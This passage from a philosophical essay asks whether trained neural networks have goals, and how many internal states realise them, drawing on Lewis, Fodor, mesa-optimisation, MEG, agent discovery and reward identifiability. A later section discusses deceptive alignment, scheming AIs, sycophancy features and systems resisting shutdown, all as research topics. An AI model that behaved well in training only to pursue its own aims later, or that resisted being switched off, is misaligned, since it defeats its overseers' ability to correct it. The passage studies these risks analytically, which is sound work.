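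This raises a different problem for Lewis's definition than circuits A and B do. Suppose all 73 numbers together are the only state that plays the role of the belief that dogs have fur, and also the only state that plays the role of the belief that fish have gills. Each role then has exactly one realiser, which satisfies the uniqueness clause. But if both terms name the same 73 numbers, the belief that dogs have fur is the same belief as the belief that fish have gills.

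Role functionalism can avoid this result. The property of having a state that leads the network to accept "Dogs have fur" differs from the property of having one that leads it to accept "Fish have gills", even if one set of weights gives the network both properties. So a theory that identifies attitudes with their realisers needs each attitude to have a unique realiser and different attitudes to have different realisers.

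### Replies to the network argument

One reply is that the networks are too small to model human memory. Ramsey and colleagues agree that they are toy models, but point out that their claim is conditional and doesn't depend on the networks being anything more. If no network of this sort could be a mind, the claim is true but unimportant.

Another reply is that the network might store its beliefs separately in a way that is hard to see. A word processor can scatter parts of one sentence across its memory, yet someone who understood the system could delete that sentence without changing the others. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that hidden storage of this kind would seriously undermine their argument, but saw no reason to expect it.

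Some evidence now comes from much larger networks. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes how researchers found that a middle layer of the language model GPT-J was important for its answer that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. They adjusted the layer so that the model put the tower in Rome. Related answers also changed, and the edited model advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. However, the prompt "Rome has a tower called" did not produce "the Eiffel Tower". The researchers seem to have changed something more general than a single answer but narrower than a belief. This suggests that functional discreteness comes in degrees, which the original argument does not allow for.

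A third reply identifies beliefs with patterns of activation. Each sentence given to Network A produces its own pattern. For "Dogs have fur", the four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. Ramsey and colleagues answer that beliefs last much longer than these patterns do. Most of us have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, but a network has only one pattern of activation at a time.

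Perhaps, then, a lasting belief is a disposition to produce a certain pattern. The philosophers Ned Block and Frank Jackson both suggested something like this. Chalmers similarly places active judgments in a network's activations and inactive beliefs in its weights. Ramsey and colleagues reply that these dispositions do not act independently. Suppose Inspector Clouseau knows two facts, each of which would show that the butler is lying. He might draw that conclusion from one fact without thinking of the other. In Network A, they argue, it makes no sense to say that one disposition helped produce an answer while another did not.

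One can also reject the first premise, that everyday psychology requires discrete states. Stich and Ravenscroft (1994) argue in *What is folk psychology?* that the term "folk psychology" is ambiguous, so it is not obvious what would settle whether it requires them. Chalmers thinks that a system can have propositional attitudes even if it isn't built around them, and that if humans turned out to be such systems, we would still need attitudes to explain one another.

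The premise that attributing a goal requires a discrete internal state seems more plausible when we want to know which of several attitudes produced an action. If we say that Alice went to the office because of her assistant and not because of her e-mails, we need to be able to separate the two desires. But when we say only that the maze network has the goal of reaching cheese, there is no second goal to separate it from.

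### Abilities that come and go together

Gareth Evans (1981) and Martin Davies (1987) asked what it means for a speaker to have *tacit knowledge* of a rule of language that guides the speaker even though he or she can't state it. They developed a test that requires more than successful prediction but less than Fodor's explicit representations.

In Evans's example, a language has ten names and ten predicates, which combine to make 100 sentences. One theory of the language is a list of 100 statements, each giving the meaning of one sentence. Another has 21 statements, one for each word and one for how to combine a name with a predicate. The two theories give the same meaning for every sentence, so checking that a speaker understands all 100 can't tell us which theory the speaker tacitly knows.

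If the speaker knows the shorter theory, one state helps explain why they understand all ten sentences that contain a particular name, but if they know only the list, their understanding of each sentence has a separate explanation. Evidence for a common cause can come from whether the speaker acquires, loses and revises these abilities together.

We can apply the test to the mouse. Imagine a room with ten places where the mouse can start and ten where the cheese can be, so there are 100 arrangements. One network stores the right direction for each arrangement in a separate entry. The other finds the two positions and uses a general rule to calculate the direction. Once fully trained, they send the mouse the right way in every arrangement. We would expect their results to differ in the following ways:

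| Evidence | Separate entries | General rule |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition: train on only 60 arrangements | correct on those 60, guesses on the rest | probably correct on most of the other 40 too |
| Loss: damage one small part | loses one arrangement | loses all ten with the cheese in a certain place, or all 100 |
| Revision: retrain it to avoid the cheese in five arrangements | changes those five | probably changes many others |

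The second network seems to have the goal of reaching the cheese, while the first seems to have 100 separate habits. Yet within the room, we can predict both networks' behaviour equally well by attributing the cheese goal to them. To find a difference in behaviour, we would have to put the cheese in an eleventh place or interfere with the networks. Block imagined an extreme version of the list, a machine that could hold a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table, and he thought it would have no intelligence.

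Evans's and Davies's test asks for a common cause, but it doesn't say whether there can be more than one. Let a be any of the abilities in a set and x an internal state. There are three possible claims:

- separate causes are enough: ∀a ∃x (x explains a);
- there is a common cause: ∃x ∀a (x explains a);
- there is exactly one common cause: ∃!x ∀a (x explains a).

The list of entries satisfies the first claim but not the second. The original maze network, with circuits A and B both active, satisfies the second but not the third, because each circuit helps explain the mouse's success in all the mazes. The test is meant to distinguish a general ability from a collection of unrelated ones, which requires only the second claim, because a general ability with two common causes is still one ability.

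Suppose instead that A worked only when the cheese was on the left and B only when it was on the right. Neither circuit would be a common cause of success in all the mazes. We could call A and B together a single state, but we could do the same with the 100 separate entries and count them as a common cause too. To prevent this, we have to test what happens when we change the parts. Damaging A would remove success only when the cheese was on the left, so the abilities would come in two bundles.

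Redundancy makes the evidence harder to collect, because the abilities disappear together only if the researcher ablates both circuits. Retraining could also change one circuit before the other, so the mouse might revise its behaviour unevenly even though each circuit follows a general rule.

The test does not require attitudes to occupy different places in a network. Two of Network A's judgments might depend on the same weights and still be gained or lost separately, as the scattered sentences in a word processor can be. Some of its judgments may have a common source. Ramsey and colleagues never trained it on "Cats have legs" or "Cats have scales", but it correctly accepted the first and rejected the second. This is only weak evidence, because a network that guessed would get both right a quarter of the time.

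In the invented chess program, lowering the bonus for reaching squares would make early queen moves less common, but would also affect the knights and bishops. This test therefore supports attributing to the program a general preference for active pieces rather than a special aim for the queen. If the queen habit had come from several unrelated features of the program, the test would give us no reason to attribute the aim, but the designer's advice to chase the queen would be just as good.

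Evans thought belief required more than passing the test. A person who believes some food is poisonous can use that belief to stay alive, warn a friend or murder an enemy, whereas tacit knowledge of grammar serves only one purpose. A similar restriction might apply to goals. A circuit that can only turn pictures of mazes into moves is a doubtful case of desire, however general its rule is.

### What language models want

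Language models have revived these disputes because they talk as if they had beliefs and desires. In *What are large language models doing*, Frankish (2024) asks whether these models converse for reasons, as we do when we ask a question because we want to know something and think the listener may have the answer.

Some philosophers take Dennett's approach. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) first defend the idea that a language model is like a printing press, and that its text gets its meaning from text that people wrote. They then consider cases where a model invents a name for a new thing, so no earlier human text could have given the name its reference. These cases would be easier to explain if the model had beliefs and intentions. *Interpretationism*, the view that a system has attitudes if they explain its behaviour well, could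 allow the model to have these attitudes without being conscious.

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's 2025 manuscript, *What does ChatGPT want? An interpretationist guide*, takes the same approach to desires. For an interpretationist, the number of internal states that steer a model's answers would not settle whether it wants something. But an interpretationist needs to know whose behaviour to interpret. The same weights can produce a cheerful assistant in one conversation and a villain in another, and *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses how to individuate minds in a language model. If we interpret each character separately, one set of weights may support many incompatible sets of goals.

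In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have both internal representations and dispositions to act. They consider several theories of representation, including ones on which a state represents what it carries information about, what causes it, or what training selected it to indicate. They argue that language models satisfy key conditions of each theory, but they leave it more open whether the models have dispositions to act. Because they require both, a model that behaved well but lacked suitable representations would not meet their standard, which puts them closer to Fodor than a pure interpretationist would be.

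Chalmers uses *generalised propositional attitudes*, which include the goals and models of the world that we attribute to simple machines such as thermostats, to avoid some of the dispute about minds. He proposes *thought logging*, an automatic record of an AI system's most important attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might include the goal of winning, the judgment that moving the queen to a certain square would probably win, and then the goal of moving it there.

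A thought log does not have to list the mechanism behind each attitude. Chalmers treats listing mechanisms as an optional extension, *mechanism logging*. For our maze network, the thought log could contain one entry, "Goal: reach the cheese", and the mechanism log could list both A and B beside it. This seems a sensible way to handle redundancy, because it separates the goal from the parts an engineer would have to edit.

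Producing such an entry for a real model would be difficult. Chalmers says that existing methods reveal concepts and belief-like states better than they reveal goals. One method is to train a *probe*, a simple classifier, to read some fact from a network's activations. Researchers did this with a network that played the board game Othello, and could tell from its activations whether a particular square held a black piece. When they changed the activations to indicate a white piece instead, the network made moves that suited the altered board. They could train the probe because they already knew where the pieces were. To train one for goals in the same way, they would need models whose goals they knew, which is one reason researchers have trained a language model towards a known objective.

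Another method uses a *sparse auto-encoder*, a second network that represents a model's activations as a small number of active *features* from a very large set. In one version of Anthropic's model Claude, about 100 features out of 34 million were active at a time. One feature was active when the model was sycophantic. As Chalmers points out, a system can flatter people without having the concept of sycophancy, so this feature might indicate a habit of flattery rather than an explicit goal. The case resembles the chess program and its queen, except that here researchers have found an internal state that goes with the habit. A follower of Fodor would still have to ask whether that state represented flattery as something to achieve, while an engineer might only want to know whether suppressing it stopped the flattery.

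## What definitions of inner optimisers and learned objectives require

AI safety researchers have their own definitions of a trained system's goals. Like Dennett and Fodor, they disagree about whether a goal needs an internal state. Their definitions are less clear about how many such states a goal may have, so we have to apply each one to examples to find out.

### Searching for a high score

The most demanding definition comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an *optimiser* if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective function, and explicitly represents that function. An objective function gives better options higher scores. A route planner that compares journeys by their length is an optimiser, but a bottle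 cap is not, because its designer, rather than the cap, searched for a shape that would keep water in.

Training is also a search, through possible weights, so there can be two optimisers. The training algorithm is the *base optimiser*, and the score it uses, such as reward, is the *base objective*. If the resulting network runs a search of its own, the network is an *inner optimiser*, which Hubinger and colleagues call a "mesa-optimiser". Its *learned objective*, or "mesa-objective", is the criterion it uses to choose between outputs, which programmers do not set directly.

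A system's *behavioural objective* is the objective its behaviour appears to optimise. More formally, it is what perfect *inverse reinforcement learning* would recover. This method infers a reward function from behaviour, although behaviour does not generally determine a single one. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, the trivial one of behaving like a bottle cap. A system can therefore have a behavioural objective without a realiser, whereas a learned objective must be explicitly represented.

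Suppose that during training, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a system maximising button presses would behave exactly like one maximising lamplight. The two systems have different learned objectives because they score their plans differently, but watching them in training would not reveal this.

By this definition, the maze network with circuits A and B is probably not an inner optimiser. It computes the direction of the cheese and turns that into a move, without scoring any alternatives. It has the behavioural objective of reaching the cheese, but "its learned objective" refers to nothing, however many circuits steer the mouse. Hubinger and colleagues allow for such networks, and in 2019 they thought training would often produce a collection of well-tuned rules of thumb rather than a search.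 They also admitted it would be hard to tell whether a given network was an inner optimiser, partly because nobody had a general and precise definition of "optimiser".

### A network with two scoring circuits

We need a network that does search to see what the definition implies about redundancy. Suppose a network generates possible routes through a maze, scores them and follows the best. It has two scoring circuits, C and D.

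Suppose first that C and D both score routes by how quickly they reach the cheese, and always give the same scores. The network adds the two scores together, which doubles every total but doesn't change which route wins. "The learned objective" could mean either the function that ranks the routes or the part of the network that represents this function. There are therefore two uniqueness conditions, where O is an objective function and x is a part of the network:

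- one objective: ∃!O (the network chooses routes by O);
- one realiser: ∃!x (x represents O in the network).

If we count functions as the same when they differ only in scale, this network meets the first condition but not the second. Hubinger and colleagues define the learned objective as a criterion, which suggests that they mean the function. They also write it as a function when they summarise how the two objectives are related, on the assumption that the inner optimiser finds the best policy for its objective:

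θ* = arg max_θ E(O_base(π_θ)), where π_θ = arg max_π E(O_mesa(π | θ)).

Here θ stands for the weights, π_θ for the policy they produce, and E for the expected value. "Arg max" means "the choice that gives the highest value". In the first equation, training chooses the weights whose policy does best by the base objective, O_base. In the second, the network follows the policy that does best by its learned objective, O_mesa. Training therefore selects the learned objective only indirectly, through the policy. The equations assume that O_mesa is a single function, however many circuits compute it.

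That assumption matters when the two circuits compute different things. Suppose C scores routes by how close they come to the cheese, and D by how close they come to the top right corner:

| Route | C's score | D's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| middle | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| right | 1 | 9 | 10 |

If the network adds the scores, it takes the middle route, which neither circuit ranks first. The learned objective is the total score, because the network uses it to choose the route. A researcher who found only C and mistook it for the learned objective would predict the wrong route, but the network would still have exactly one learned objective.

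Now suppose the network follows the circuit with the larger gap between its two highest-scoring open routes, instead of adding the circuits' scores. With all three routes open, C scores left highest by 2 points and D scores right highest by 3, so the mouse goes right. If a wall blocks the middle route, C scores left highest by 8 points and D scores right highest by 7, so the mouse goes left. No single fixed set of scores could produce both choices, because if the right-hand route scores highest of the three, it still beats the left-hand one when the middle route is closed.

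This network searches and has two explicit objectives, so it seems to qualify as an inner optimiser, yet it has no single criterion for choosing between routes. We could invent a function that scores each route differently depending on which others are open, but if we can fit a function to any behaviour, we can also fit one to a bottle cap, which is not an optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search will give a system coherent objectives, but say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

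Saying that the network contains two inner optimisers doesn't easily solve the problem, because Hubinger and colleagues warn that an inner optimiser is a whole network that carries out an optimisation process, not a subagent inside it. It seems better to say that this network has two learned objectives, and to describe separately how it settles conflicts between them. This keeps the definition except for the word "the", which implies that there is only one learned objective.

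### Goals as patterns of behaviour

Adam Shimi, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that goal-directedness is a property of a system's behaviour, not of its internal structure. In his view, two systems that would behave alike in every possible environment are equally goal-directed, even if one of them is a huge lookup table. He reasoned that we ask about goals to predict things such as whether a system is safe, and that safety depends only on what the system does.

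One critic answered with an analogy to anger. Knowing that somebody is angry helps us predict whether they will punch us, but anger is not a pattern of punching, because an angry person may go to bed and a calm one may throw punches in a boxing gym. Goals might similarly cause behaviour without being definable in terms of it. Shimi conceded that his original argument probably failed but kept his conclusion. In *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, he writes that what we really care about is a range of possible behaviours, some of which worry us.

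The same critic gave the example of AlphaGo, whose full program searches through many possible games, while one of its networks can play well without searching. Observers would find it hard to tell the two apart by their moves, but knowing which one is playing helps to predict what it will do on an unfamiliar board. Shimi can reply that a system's complete behaviour already includes what it does on unfamiliar boards. That seems right, but nobody observes the complete behaviour, and Shimi accepts that in practice we have to learn about it partly from the system's internals.

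A system's complete behaviour includes what it would do in any maze, but not what it would do after a researcher ablated circuit A, because ablation changes the system. A network with two circuits could therefore behave exactly like a network with one. Under Shimi's definition, which requires no internal realiser, the two networks would be equally goal-directed.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* allows "goal-directed" to have both a behavioural and a mechanistic sense, and compares these to two ways of classifying abstract machines. In a *non-deterministic* machine, the same state and input can lead to more than one next state. A deterministic machine that emulates one is non-deterministic in its behaviour but not in its mechanism. Likewise, two people don't contradict each other if one calls the maze network goal-directed because of how the mouse moves and the other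 denies it because the network does no search.

### Calculating how well a goal fits

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* turns the behavioural idea into a number, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* or MEG. We start with a candidate goal, expressed as a *utility function* U that gives each outcome a value. We then consider model policies that pursue U with different degrees of success but are otherwise as random as possible. MEG measures how much better the best of these models predicts the system than random guessing does:

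MEG_U(π) = max_π′ E_π [ Σ (log π′(d | s) − log(1/n)) ].

Here π is the system's policy, π′ is one of the model policies, d is a decision, s is the information available when making it, and n is the number of options. The sum covers all the system's decisions.

The paper's example is a mouse that has to go left or right once, and goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The best model policy does the same. Using natural logarithms, the model's average score is

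0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 ≈ −0.50.

Random guessing scores log 0.5 ≈ −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese has an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random has an MEG of 0.

We can do the same for the invented maze network if we suppose that the mouse comes to a single junction and turns towards the cheese with the success rates from the ablation experiment. Its MEG is 0.53 with both circuits active (96%), 0.47 with only A (94%) and 0.44 with only B (93%). Ablating a circuit lowers the score only because the mouse makes more mistakes. A network with one circuit and a success rate of 96% would also score 0.53, because the formula has no term for the network's internal states.

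A mouse that goes *away* from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19 on this measure, because the position of the cheese predicts its moves equally well. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative in such cases. The score also depends on which outcomes we consider. Every deterministic policy can get the maximum score for being directed at its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues think it would not be very insightful to measure how far a language model is directed at the text it outputs.

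The best-fitting goal can also differ from the one the researchers had in mind. MacDermott and colleagues calculated optimal policies for an agent on a 4-by-10 grid, and widened the target area from one square to as many as four. As the task became easier, the policies' scores for the true reward fell, because doing well became weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation. The scores stayed higher when an algorithm searched for the best-fitting utility function instead, because the agent always headed for the nearest target squares and so appeared to have only those as its goal.

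### Would the system adapt?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. This excludes systems that produce a good result by accident. The paper gives the example of a rock that blocks a pipe because it happens to be the right size. The rock would not change if the pipe were wider, whereas a firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

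They illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

compared with 0.30 if it chooses left. Now suppose the ice gets worse and the mouse slips three times out of four. The two chances swap, so it should choose left. A mouse that learns about the ice and changes its choice is an agent by this test. A mouse that always goes right is not, even though it did just as well on the original ice.

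By this standard, a trained network is generally not an agent. Suppose we swap the left and right controls of the maze network after training. The mouse will keep turning away from the cheese at junctions, because the network's weights are fixed. If we had swapped the controls before training, the network would have learned to give the opposite outputs. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent, but not, in general, the policy it produces. They treat thermostats in the same way. A thermostat would not adapt if the heater began to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known that it would.

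This definition also requires no particular state inside the network. But if we count the training process as part of the system, we may misidentify what the trained agent pursues. Training in CoinRun adapts the agent's policy to wherever the coins are, so the combined system seems to be directed at coins. Yet the agent trained with the coin always at the far right ran past coins placed elsewhere. To explain that, we need to attribute a goal to the agent itself.

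Some trained systems might pass the test on their own. Kenton and colleagues note that we can easily tell a human that an action now has different consequences. If we told a language model that its controls were reversed and it reversed its moves, it would have adapted without any change to its weights.

Kenton et al. and MacDermott et al. both define an agent's utility as the sum of its separate utility variables. By this definition, a system that pursues both the cheese and the corner has a single overall objective. The definition fits the planning network when it adds C's and D's scores, but not when it follows the circuit with the stronger preference.

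### Looking for the goal inside

Rajcic and Søgaard criticise both behavioural measures and attempts to detect goals inside a network. Their example against behavioural measures is a mouse in a grid that contains no cheese. Every strategy is equally good there, so we can't distinguish searching for cheese from wandering at random. The mouse's MEG score is 0 whatever it does, and they point out that this is also the highest score available. But MacDermott and colleagues say that MEG measures the *evidence* for a goal, and that a lack of evidence doesn't mean there is no goal. The example therefore shows that MEG can be uninformative, but it doesn't show that there is no fact about what the mouse wants.

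Their objection about groups is more practical. If two mice compete for the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects it to do. The computation this requires grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether goals are visible in a network's internals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained probes to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance. The researchers concluded that goals have no "unique keys" in such networks, though they allowed that the probes' limitations might explain the result.

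This experiment compares different networks, so it bears on multiple realisation rather than on redundancy. Each network could have exactly one set of weights for its task, and the probes could still fail because those sets differed between networks. Sorting data points is also very different from pursuing a goal. Changing parts of a single network and observing the effects would be a more useful way to find out whether it has several realisers or none.

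*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes using interventions of this kind to distinguish the mere appearance of a goal from mechanisms that "genuinely store and stabilise goal information". The proposal is stricter than the behavioural definitions because it requires at least one realiser, but it does not obviously require exactly one. As with ablation, redundancy could still mislead a researcher using these tests unless she disturbed circuits A and B together as well as separately.

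Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined the behavioural and internal approaches in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They compared a language model's moves on a grid with an optimal policy and analysed its internal representations. Using both helps because a system may fail to reach a goal through lack of ability rather than lack of the goal, and behaviour alone may not show which.

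### The dispute over goal realism

Some arguments about the dangers of AI seem to rely on the view that a goal is a replaceable part. On this view, a system has general machinery for making plans and a slot that holds its goal, and we could replace "reach the cheese" with "gain power" without changing the machinery. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope call this view *goal realism* and argue against it.

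Anyone who pictures an objective as filling a slot may be tempted to count the objectives that could fill it. Hubinger and colleagues give an argument of this type. Suppose every door in a network's training mazes is red. The objectives "reach a door" and "reach something red" then fit the training equally well, and many more objectives might fit in a more complicated environment. Only a few of them would match the base objective everywhere, so Hubinger and colleagues expect most inner optimisers that do well in training to have some other objective.

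Training may not produce a slot, which is a problem for this argument. The maze network only had to find cheese, so it did not need a part that could hold other goals. The network that Mini and colleagues studied is a less clear case, because editing one activation redirects the mouse, which is a little like changing the contents of a slot.

We also can't infer from a count of objectives how likely training is to produce each one. There are far more ways to fit a set of training examples and fail on new ones than to succeed on both, yet trained networks often succeed on new examples. This objection applies whether we count the contents of a slot or patterns of behaviour.

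Even so, a system without a separate slot for its goal could have a dangerous goal. In *Scheming AIs*, a 2023 report on whether AI systems might behave well during training in order to gain power later, Carlsmith distinguishes "clean" from "messy" goal-directedness. A clean system has an explicit goal that can be separated from the general machinery that pursues it, while in a messy system the two are tangled together, as they may be in people. People still make and carry out long-term plans, so a messy system might too. The worry that a powerful AI system is hard to direct at any intended goal therefore doesn't depend on the system being neatly organised around a single objective.

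The dispute over goal realism also does not depend on how many realisers a goal has. A system with a separate slot for its goal could have a second such slot and use both, like the house with two thermostats. A system without a separate slot could still have only one realiser, consisting of nearly all its weights. Evidence that a network has no separate goal slot is therefore not evidence that its goal has several realisers.

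### What arguments about risk need

The argument from goal misgeneralisation, the kind of failure seen in CoinRun, requires only that the agent consistently pursue a goal. Researchers could establish this by moving the coin and observing where the agent went, without finding an internal state representing the end of the level.

The same is true of the argument that AI systems will seek resources or resist being switched off because this helps with many other goals. It requires a system that reliably pursues some goal and can tell which steps would help, but the goal could be spread throughout the network. MacDermott and colleagues prove a related result about behaviour. Suppose the mouse can reach the cheese only through a gate, and that once we know whether it has passed through, its earlier moves don't help us predict whether it will get the cheese. The mouse's MEG for the gate must then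 be at least as high as its MEG for the cheese. A means to an end can therefore score as high as the goal itself, however the system works internally. The proof doesn't cover cases where the system could reach its goal by other means.

Counting arguments depend more heavily on a separable goal. If we can vary a system's goal while keeping its abilities fixed, it makes sense to ask how many of the possible goals are dangerous. If the goal can't be separated from the abilities, we have to compare whole networks or policies and know how likely training is to produce each one.

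*Deceptive alignment* is a mixed case. Hubinger and colleagues use the term for an inner optimiser that works out the base objective and pursues it during training only as a means to its own, different objective. We can't identify the optimiser's own objective from the system's good behaviour in training, but the basic scenario needs only an aim that remains stable until the system has an opportunity to act on it, which even a messy system might have.

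Some of the reasons for expecting deceptive alignment assume a separable goal. Hubinger and colleagues describe a race between two processes, in which the system's understanding of the base objective improves while training brings its learned objective closer to that objective. If the first process is faster, the system may understand the base objective before its learned objective matches it. This race makes sense only if the system's understanding can improve while its learned objective stays roughly the same. If the same weights encode both, as they encoded many different judgments in Ramsey and colleagues' Network A, a change to one might also change the other, and it would be much harder to say which process was ahead.

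## When the same behaviour fits several goals

When circuit B in the maze network is disabled, only A's weights play the role of the network's goal. We have called that goal "reaching the cheese", but the mouse would make exactly the same moves if the goal were to reach anything that looks like cheese from above. The uniqueness clause gives us no basis for preferring one description over the other. Elliott calls this role indeterminacy, and it can arise however many realisers a goal has.

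A system's goal is indeterminate only if two descriptions of it would fit equally well whatever tests we ran. A lack of evidence is not enough, as we saw with the two networks that behaved alike in corner mazes.

### From behaviour back to reward

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward from behaviour, usually by assuming that the behaviour is the best possible or close to it. Engineers can use it when a task is easier to demonstrate than to describe in a formula.

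The method never has just one answer. If every move earns 0, every policy is optimal, so a reward of zero fits whatever the mouse does. Doubling all the rewards doesn't change which policy is best.

A less obvious change is *potential shaping*. According to Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that it always preserves the set of optimal policies. The new reward R′ for moving from state s to state s′ is

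R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here R is the old reward. The *discount rate* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The *potential* Φ assigns a number to each state. We can choose these numbers freely, except that any state where the episode ends must get 0.

Suppose the mouse's world has three states: the start, a passage, and the cheese, where the episode ends. At the start the mouse can wait or enter the passage, and in the passage it can go back or go on to the cheese. Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 10 in the passage and 0 elsewhere.

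| Move | R | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | R′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| wait at the start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| start to passage | 0 | +9 | 9 |
| passage to start | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| passage to cheese | 10 | −10 | 0 |

R and R′ have the same best policy, even though R rewards reaching the cheese, while R′ gives nothing for the cheese and seems to describe an animal that likes entering passages and hates leaving them the way it came. Going straight to the cheese is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 under R and 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9 under R′, and waiting one step first lowers both totals to 8.1. In the passage, going on is worth 10 under R and 0 under R′. Going back and then returning is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 under R and −10 + 0.9 × 9 = −1.9 under R′, so going on is better by 1.9 in both cases.

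This works for any potential because the additions cancel along a route. Each state's potential is added when the mouse arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so the total for a route changes only by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The totals for all routes from the same state therefore change by the same amount.

Changing how the world responds to the mouse's moves wouldn't separate R from R′, because the proof holds whatever the moves lead to. It seems best to treat them as two ways of writing one goal, like a temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. But a network that stored R′ would contain a large number for entering the passage and a zero for the cheese, so a researcher who looked for its goal in its internals could easily conclude that the goal was to enter passages.

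### What each kind of evidence leaves open

Skalse and colleagues worked out which rewards remain possible after a researcher has seen unlimited data of various kinds. Some of their results are as follows:

| Unlimited data about | Rewards that still fit |
|---|---|
| an optimal policy that uses every best move | all those that make the same moves best |
| a noisy policy that favours better moves | those that differ by shaping, or by redistributing reward among a move's possible outcomes |
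| noisy choices between complete routes | those that differ by shaping with the same potential at every starting state, or on moves nobody can reach |
| noisy choices between pieces of routes | those that differ only on impossible moves |

It may seem odd that noise helps. If someone always picks the better of two routes, we learn only which is better. In the model of noise that Skalse and colleagues use, the chance of picking the second of two routes is

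e^(βG₂) / (e^(βG₁) + e^(βG₂)),

where G₁ and G₂ are the routes' total discounted rewards and β sets how reliable the chooser is. If β is 1 and someone picks the second route 73% of the time, it must be worth about 1 more than the first. The frequency of mistakes therefore reveals the size of the difference, provided that people really do make mistakes in this way.

Choices between pieces of routes could separate R from R′, since only R′ puts a value on entering the passage and stopping there. But we cannot ask a network that only outputs moves to compare pieces of routes, so we have only the first two kinds of data for the maze network. A noisy mouse would also make the same mistakes under R as under R′, because the gaps in value between its options are the same.

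Redistribution causes more trouble than shaping. Suppose the mouse jumps from an icy square and is equally likely to land on the cheese or in a corner. A reward of 8 for the cheese and 0 for the corner makes the jump worth 4 on average, and so does a reward of 0 for the cheese and 8 for the corner. If the ice melts and the jump always lands on the cheese, it is worth 8 under the first reward and 0 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when the results of a move change, a reward that fitted perfectly before the change can give that move any average value afterwards. The proof requires rewards that depend on where a move leads, as they do here.

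They also point out that we often don't need to choose between the remaining rewards. If we only want the best policy for the same environment, any of them will do for most of these kinds of data. The choice matters when we want to predict what a system will do in a new environment, which is the usual reason for asking about an AI system's goal. Data from several environments can narrow the choice.

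### Who wants what, and how badly they plan

All these results assume that we know how well the system plans. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They treat an agent as a pair (p, R), where R is its reward and the *planner* p is a function that turns any reward into a policy. A pair is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π.

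With no limits on the planner, every reward is compatible with every policy. For any R, we can choose a planner that ignores its input and always produces π. The pairs that cause trouble include these:

- a sensible planner p with a sensible reward R, such as 10 for reaching cheese;
- the reversed planner −p with the reward −R, where −p does with any reward what p would do with its negative;
- a planner that ignores reward and always produces π, with a reward of zero;
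- a planner that always takes the move with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for each move that π makes and 0 for any other.

The mouse may want cheese and be good at getting it, hate cheese and be hopeless at avoiding it, want nothing, or want to make exactly the moves it makes. All four interpretations predict the same moves in every maze, so watching the mouse in more mazes can't show which is right. An assistant that tried to give the mouse what it wanted could go seriously wrong, because two of the interpretations assign exactly opposite rewards.

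Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest pair doesn't work, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Take the program for the simplest compatible pair. Adding an instruction to run its planner on its reward gives a program for π. A few more lines turn that program into "ignore the reward and do this" or "get 1 for doing this", so the two degenerate pairs are at most slightly longer than the simplest pair. The reversed pair is also about as long as the original, since it only adds two minus signs.

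The proof allows for a small difference in length, which depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account of a human being would be much longer than the degenerate ones. They point out that such an account would have to include the exact strength of each human bias. In one experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

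They conclude that we need *normative assumptions* about what counts as rational or what an agent is likely to want, and that we can't get these from observation alone. People agree fairly often about what others want, so they must share some such assumptions.

### Charity and natural goals

Lewis had proposed assumptions like these for people. In "Radical Interpretation" he imagines that we know all the physical facts about a man called Karl and have to work out his beliefs, his desires and what his words mean. The right answer is the one that best satisfies certain general principles. In a later postscript he applies these principles to Karl's whole kind, as he had done with pain, instead of to Karl alone.

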